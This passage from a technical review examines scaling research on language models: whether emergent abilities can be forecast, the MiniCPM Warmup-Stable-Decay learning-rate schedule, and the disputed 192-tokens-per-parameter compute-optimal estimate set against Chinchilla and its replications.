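They also found that at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. They could create it in image models by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error fell below a chosen cut-off. They claimed only that the reported cases might well come from the analysis, and did not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

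Hu accepts the second cause, the shortage of data, but rejects the first. PassUntil addresses the shortage by drawing more answers to each question instead of adding questions. Hu and colleagues object that a smoother metric doesn't explain why the score people care about, such as the share of programs that run correctly, rises so sharply. The objection is fair, because a developer who knows that a model gets more tokens right still can't tell when its programs will start to work. Smooth metrics can still help with forecasting, and Hu's own method used test loss to forecast performance on the hardest questions. The team replies that loss became informative only after they had measured how it relates to success rates.

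The strongest evidence that some abilities have a real threshold comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested them on 12 datasets throughout training. Models of different sizes scored about the same at the same loss. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and the GSM8K word problems in English and Chinese, models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2.

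Du and colleagues then re-scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can reveal very small gains, but the threshold remained. This result is a serious problem for the view that emergence is only a matter of metrics. It doesn't contradict Hu's forecasts, because PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests.

The flat stretch on GSM8K probably comes partly from coarse measurement. Schaeffer and colleagues later sampled many answers from the Pythia models, which let them track GSM8K success rates over a roughly 100,000-fold range of training compute. A smooth curve fitted those rates reasonably well.

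Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast the threshold itself. When they continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on examples of the task, the ability appeared at a higher loss, meaning in a weaker model, and more examples raised that loss further. They extrapolated this trend back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate the loss at which untuned models would begin to improve. On four tests, their estimates were within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability appeared in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

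The method works on multiple-choice tests, but it can't forecast far ahead. It could forecast the threshold from models trained with about a quarter of the necessary computation on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two tests. Snell and colleagues also report that a model would score 2.6 percent on GSM8K by always giving the most common answer in the training questions, which is a reason to be cautious about tiny success rates on that test.

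In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) attribute sudden jumps in test scores to averaging easy and hard questions together. They sorted the questions in six multiple-choice tests by difficulty and compared the results of 56 models. On hard questions, larger models at first did worse and then better. For example, one question about thermodynamics contained the word "doesn't", and smaller models tended to choose an answer that would have been right without it. On easy questions, performance rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until both turned upward, and the overall score then jumped.

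Wu and Lo used this pattern to forecast the jump on three tests, and their forecasts were better than those from a standard S-shaped curve. However, they fitted their curves to the models below the jump, which they had located using the full results. A forecaster working in advance would not know where it was. Their results still support studying questions separately, as Hu did with the programming problems but not with the accelerating tasks.

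### How well forecasts have held up since

Later tests have given mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu (Michael Hu of New York University) and Cho re-examined published results on 46 tasks. Scores on only 18 of them (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Scores on the rest jumped, fell, reversed direction, fluctuated or showed no trend. Small changes in the experiment could also change the pattern. For example, CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, gave a clean curve in one research group's models and an irregular one in another's.

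Lourie and colleagues used ordinary scores, so finer measurement might have made some of the 28 irregular tasks predictable. It would not have helped on tasks where larger models really did worse.

Apple researchers had more success in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted their version of Hu's law to scores on 12 tests. Their forecasts for models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation than those in the fit were off by about 2 percentage points on average. But they fitted only scores at least 5 points above chance, and forecasts became reliable only beyond a level of computation that varied by task. Their results support the law for abilities that are already visible, but they didn't test it at the tiny success rates where Hu saw acceleration.

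According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), simple scaling laws often hold in controlled experiments but frequently fail in realistic settings, where developers train their models in different ways. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes reliable forecasting of task scores as a continuing challenge, even with carefully chosen metrics.

### The safety warning

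Hu holds that some apparently emergent abilities are predictable and others are not yet. Emoji Movie, a common example of emergence, followed the task scaling law closely enough to be forecast. The team could fit curves to the accelerating tasks only after measuring them, and does not claim it can predict every task.

In the paper's ethical statement, Hu and colleagues treat the accelerating abilities as a safety concern. They warn that a curve fitted to early progress may mislead, because an unknown, stronger circuit could take over once a model is large enough. They call for more research into how models work internally.

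In the invented example, a straight line through the first two sizes in the two-circuit column would forecast a success rate of 28 percent at N = 100, but the true rate is 45 percent. If the ability were dangerous, developers would be less prepared than they thought. They could still use PassUntil to detect that the ability existed, since small models would succeed occasionally.

Five tasks with 20 questions each, tested on models no larger than 2.4 billion parameters, are weak evidence that accelerated emergence is common. But if success rates do accelerate, a straight line fitted to small models will underestimate how well larger models do, whether or not the circuit explanation is right.

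## MiniCPM: the Warmup-Stable-Decay schedule and how much data a small model needs

MiniCPM used small models to choose how to train a larger model and how much data to give it, while PassUntil used them to forecast a larger model's scores. MiniCPM's two main models have 1.2 and 2.4 billion parameters.

Before training the MiniCPM models, Hu and colleagues ran tests they called wind tunnel experiments. They searched for good settings on a model with 9 million parameters, then used published rules to rescale the starting values and learning rates for larger models. With these rules, the best learning rate stayed near 0.01 for models from 40 million to 500 million parameters, and a simple check at 2.1 billion parameters gave a consistent result.

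In early 2024 the larger model was among the best of its size. It averaged 52.3 percent over 11 tests, ahead of Mistral-7B at 49.0 and Llama2-13B at 41.5. The comparison somewhat favoured MiniCPM, because the team had fine-tuned it on instructions and exam-style questions but tested the other two as base models.

### Why a cosine schedule needs an end point

Most developers at the time used a cosine schedule. After a short warmup, the learning rate follows half a cosine wave from its maximum, η, down to a tenth of that:

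learning rate at step s = η × [0.55 + 0.45 cos(πs/P)]

P is the step at which the learning rate reaches its minimum, so a developer has to choose the length of the run before it starts. Halfway through, the rate is still 55 percent of its maximum, and a model saved at that point hasn't had the small final updates. A run that continues past P learns slowly because the rate is already low.

Hu and colleagues tested this on a model with 36 million parameters. They stopped training at 20, 40, 60 and 80 tokens per parameter, and each time the schedule whose P matched the length of the run gave the lowest loss. Measuring a model fairly at four amounts of data therefore required four runs from scratch.

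### Holding the rate, then lowering it

Warmup-Stable-Decay (WSD) separates the period of large updates from the period of small ones:

- Warmup, while s < W: the learning rate is (s/W) × η.
- Stable, from step W to step T: the learning rate is η.
- Decay, from step T to the final step S: the learning rate is f(s − T) × η, where f falls from 1 towards 0.

For the MiniCPM models, the team chose an f that halves the rate every 5,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens.

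The first two stages don't depend on when training will end. A developer can save a copy of the model at any point in the stable stage, run the decay on that copy to get a finished model, and continue training the original at the full learning rate. The team also built a version that accepts inputs of 128,000 tokens from the 2.4-billion-parameter model's last checkpoint of the stable stage.

In tests on the 36-million-parameter model, the loss fell slowly during the stable stage and then dropped sharply once the decay began, ending at or below that of the matching cosine run. The team started decays of various lengths at 40, 60 and 80 tokens per parameter. A decay lasting 10 percent of the total tokens was enough for the best results, but 2.5 percent was too short.

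Similar schedules already existed. Hu and colleagues say the closest to theirs is the one in DeepSeek's first language model paper, which lowers the learning rate in steps. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) credits three other groups with studying such schedules independently, the earliest in 2022.

### Why the loss drops at the end

The drop is puzzling because the parameters change least when the loss falls fastest. Hu and colleagues recorded the gradient, the direction of steepest change in the loss, at every step of training a 0.2-billion-parameter model. Once the decay began, successive gradients mostly pointed in similar directions, which suggests that the updates no longer cancelled each other out.

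Wen and colleagues explain this by comparing the loss landscape to a river valley. Position represents the model's parameters, and height represents its loss. The valley has steep sides, and the river at the bottom slopes gently downhill. With a high learning rate, the model moves quickly downstream but also bounces between the sides, which keeps it above the river and hides most of this progress. Lowering the rate lets the model settle towards the river, and the loss falls.

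They tested this picture by measuring the loss along a straight line between two saved models. The loss dipped in the middle between two models from the stable stage, as it would between opposite sides of a valley, and fell steadily between two from the decay stage. They suggest that the river direction corresponds to text with one predictable continuation, such as facts, and the steep sides to text that could continue in many ways. They showed that such a landscape can arise in a toy model that predicts each word from the one before, which makes the suggestion plausible but doesn't establish it for large models.

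Since the decay stage makes some progress downstream in this picture, Wen and colleagues continued training from the decayed model instead of the copy saved before the decay. In models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, this gave a lower loss than ordinary WSD for the same computation. They also confirmed that the exact length of the decay matters little if it is near 10 percent.

### How WSD compares with other schedules

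Hu is third author of a formula that predicts the loss under any schedule in which the rate only falls after warmup. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, write the loss at step t as

L(t) = L0 + A × S(t)^−α − LD(t)

S(t) is the sum of the learning rates used so far, so the first two terms treat a step at half the rate as half a step. LD(t) is the extra reduction in loss from lowering the rate. It grows with the size of each cut and the amount of training since, then levels off. After fitting the constants to at most three runs, the team accurately predicted entire loss curves for schedules it had not used in the fit.

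Luo and colleagues then searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. The schedule they found held the learning rate constant and then lowered it, much like WSD. On a model with 400 million parameters, it slightly outperformed both WSD and cosine schedules.

A simpler schedule can also beat WSD when the length of the run is known in advance. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) lowered the learning rate in a straight line from the end of warmup to zero. On a 610-million-parameter model with 80 tokens per parameter, this gave a loss about 0.84 percent below that of the best WSD run. WSD still beat the common practice of stopping the decay at a tenth of the maximum rate. The cosine runs that WSD matched in the MiniCPM tests were therefore not the strongest possible comparison.

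Bergsma and colleagues also found that the best constant learning rate for WSD falls as runs get longer. A developer can extend a WSD run at will, but the rate chosen at the start will gradually become too high.

Developers of very large models still value this flexibility. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, both of its models used a warmup of 2,000 steps, a constant learning rate for most of training, and a cosine-shaped decay to a tenth of that rate near the end. This schedule has the same three stages as WSD, though the paper doesn't use that name.

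### Saving the best data for the decay

Hu and colleagues reasoned that if a model improves so much during the decay, it should see its best data then. Their usual procedure was to finish the decay on ordinary text and then fine-tune the model on instructions and worked answers. They also tried mixing high-quality text and the fine-tuning data into the decay stage, and still fine-tuned the model afterwards.

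| Test | 2.4B, ordinary decay | 2.4B, better data in decay | 1.2B, ordinary decay | 1.2B, ordinary decay, double fine-tuning | 1.2B, better data in decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 40.0 | 52.6 | 40.9 | 41.2 | 49.1 |
| MMLU | 44.6 | 50.9 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GSM8K | 27.7 | 42.3 | 34.2 | 34.4 | 31.8 |
| MATH | 5.1 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| HumanEval | 27.7 | 30.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 44.5 |

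The 2.4-billion-parameter runs started from an earlier point in training, so the two sizes aren't comparable. Within each size, most scores rose, with large gains on the Chinese exam C-Eval, though the smaller model lost more than two points on GSM8K. Doubling the fine-tuning from 6 to 12 billion tokens hardly helped the smaller model, so the timing or mixture of the data seems to matter more than adding fine-tuning tokens at the end.

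The trial can't separate the effect of better data from that of more relevant data, because the additions included school textbooks and exam questions, which resemble several of the tests. No run spread the same material over all of training, so the trial also doesn't show that the decay stage is the best place for it. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that with a linear decay to zero, the very end of training may be too late for the best data, since their models most closely fitted text seen slightly earlier.

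### How the team arrived at 192 tokens per parameter

WSD reduced the compute needed to study how loss depends on model size and data together. To fit their loss formula, the team ran decays from six points in the stable stage of each of their six models, at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 tokens per parameter. Separate cosine runs of those lengths would have used 210 tokens per parameter for each model. One stable run with six decays, each 10 percent as long as the stable training before it, uses about 81, a saving of about 60 percent. Hu and colleagues describe the reduction as going from quadratic to linear in the number of settings, because they treat the compute used by the decays as negligible.

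The formula was L = C_N N^−α + C_D D^−β + L0. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. For a fixed C, replacing D with C/6N and finding the N with the lowest loss gives the compute-optimal ratio:

D/N = K^−2 × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β)), where K = (αC_N / βC_D)^(1/(α+β))

The team found α slightly larger than β, so the best ratio of training tokens to parameters rises by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in computation. If the two were equal, the ratio would be the same at every scale. On average, the team estimated the best ratio at 192 tokens per parameter. The accepted figure was about 20, from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced.

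### Problems with the estimate

The largest ratio of tokens to parameters the team measured was 60, so 192 is an extrapolation to more than three times that. At equal computation, a model half the size is trained on twice as many tokens, so its ratio is four times as high. If the optimum were 192, the smaller model should have performed better in every equal-compute comparison within the measured range. Such results would show that the optimum is above 60, but the team could estimate how far above only from the formula.

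Hu and colleagues describe their plots differently, saying that smaller models perform better than larger ones at low computation and worse at high computation. Where two sizes perform equally well with the same computation, the best size lies between them. If any of these crossovers fell within the measured range, the optimum at that point would have to be below 60.

The fitted curve is also very flat. With the team's average exponents, training at 60 tokens per parameter instead of 192 would raise the reducible part of the loss by only about 1 percent, and training at 20 by about 4 percent. Small errors in the fit can therefore move the estimated optimum a long way. The team acknowledges that the formula fitted poorly at the last checkpoints of two of the six models, which are the points closest to the region the team was extrapolating into.

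As supporting evidence, the team read the loss curves off a graph in Meta's Llama 2 paper. They looked for the amount of computation at which a larger model matches the loss of a smaller one, and took the smaller model's ratio of tokens to parameters there as the optimum. Their formula gives about 99 tokens per parameter for the 13-billion-parameter model and 72 for the 34-billion one. Both are well below 192, and they are upper limits, because the best model size lies between the two sizes with equal loss. The larger model in each pair gives a lower limit, about 14 and 17. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 38 and 35, much closer to Chinchilla's figure. Hu and colleagues call their estimate rough.

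### What replications of Chinchilla found

The Chinchilla paper used more than 400 models and three estimation methods. The third method fitted the same formula that MiniCPM later used, and its result disagreed with the other two. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that the third method's published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a graph, fitted the formula again and got about 20, in line with the other methods. The original researchers confirmed that the discrepancy arose because their fitting program had stopped too early.

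The figure of 20 has held up fairly well:

- Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found three ways to count the parameters of the Chinchilla models, differing by up to 15 percent. All three gave a ratio of about 20.
- *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 on two newer collections of web text, with no clear change as computation grows.
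- Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that the popular second method can be biased. On Meta's Llama 3 data, it recommended about 60 percent too many tokens. The error would waste only 6.5 percent of the computation, another sign of how flat the curve is.

Differences in the data and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, affect the best ratio but don't easily explain a gap of almost ten times. DeepSeek's researchers found that better data lowers the best ratio, so MiniCPM's careful filtering should have lowered it. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the best number of bytes of text per parameter is nearly constant, so a model needs fewer tokens when each token holds more text. MiniCPM's larger tokenizer fits about 20 percent more text into each token than Llama 2's, which also points to a lower ratio.

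Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*. They too used WSD and left embeddings out of the parameter count, but their measurements extend to 400 tokens per parameter without repeating any data. One of their standard models, with 85 million parameters, reached a loss of 2.423 at 200 tokens per parameter. Another, with 206 million, reached 2.389 at only 25 tokens per parameter, using about a quarter less computation. If 192 tokens per parameter were close to the optimum for these models, the smaller one should have reached the lower loss. Their fitted formula gives an optimum of roughly 17 to 22 tokens per parameter for models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters.

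Huang and colleagues also found that a formula that adds a size term and a data term, as MiniCPM's and Chinchilla's do, had about three times the fitting error of one in which the larger term dominates. *Skaling* (2026) compares the additive formula with a similar alternative on runs from an earlier study. For extrapolation to more data, which MiniCPM also did, the alternative had less than half the error of the additive formula.

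Different data or training settings could still have made MiniCPM's true optimum higher than 20 tokens per parameter. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, finds that such choices can significantly change a study's conclusions. But 192 is probably several times too high, and the team did not train a large model to check it.

### Training longer to make a model cheaper to run

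A developer can have good reasons to train far beyond the compute-optimal ratio. That ratio minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute, without counting the cost of using the model afterwards. A small model costs less to run per token, so a company that expects heavy use may spend more on training to get the same quality from a smaller model.

Hu and colleagues estimated this tradeoff for two of their test models. Their 36-million-parameter model could match one with 170 million parameters if they trained it with about four times as much computation, and it would then need about a fifth as much computation per use. By a rough calculation, these savings would offset the extra training computation after the model had processed about 75 billion tokens in use. The small model would need about 3,400 training tokens per parameter, so the tradeoff makes sense only because of the savings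 in use.

The team applied this reasoning to MiniCPM. It trained each of the two models on 1.1 trillion tokens, about 460 per parameter for the larger model and 920 for the smaller, well above even the team's own optimum. After compression to 2 gigabytes, the larger model generated 18 tokens per second on an iPhone 15 Pro.

Such training is now normal for small models. Huang and colleagues collected figures for 257 base models and found these medians for those that use all their parameters on every token:

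| Model size | Median tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Below 1 billion | about 6,800 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 |

Czech and colleagues report that the largest models are often still trained near the compute-optimal ratio. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the ratio depends on whether one counts all the parameters or only the active ones. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, but only about 21 per parameter overall.

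Repeated sampling strengthens the case for small models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) considers a compute budget that covers both training and drawing several answers to each question. Under this budget, training a smaller model for longer is best because each extra answer takes less compute.
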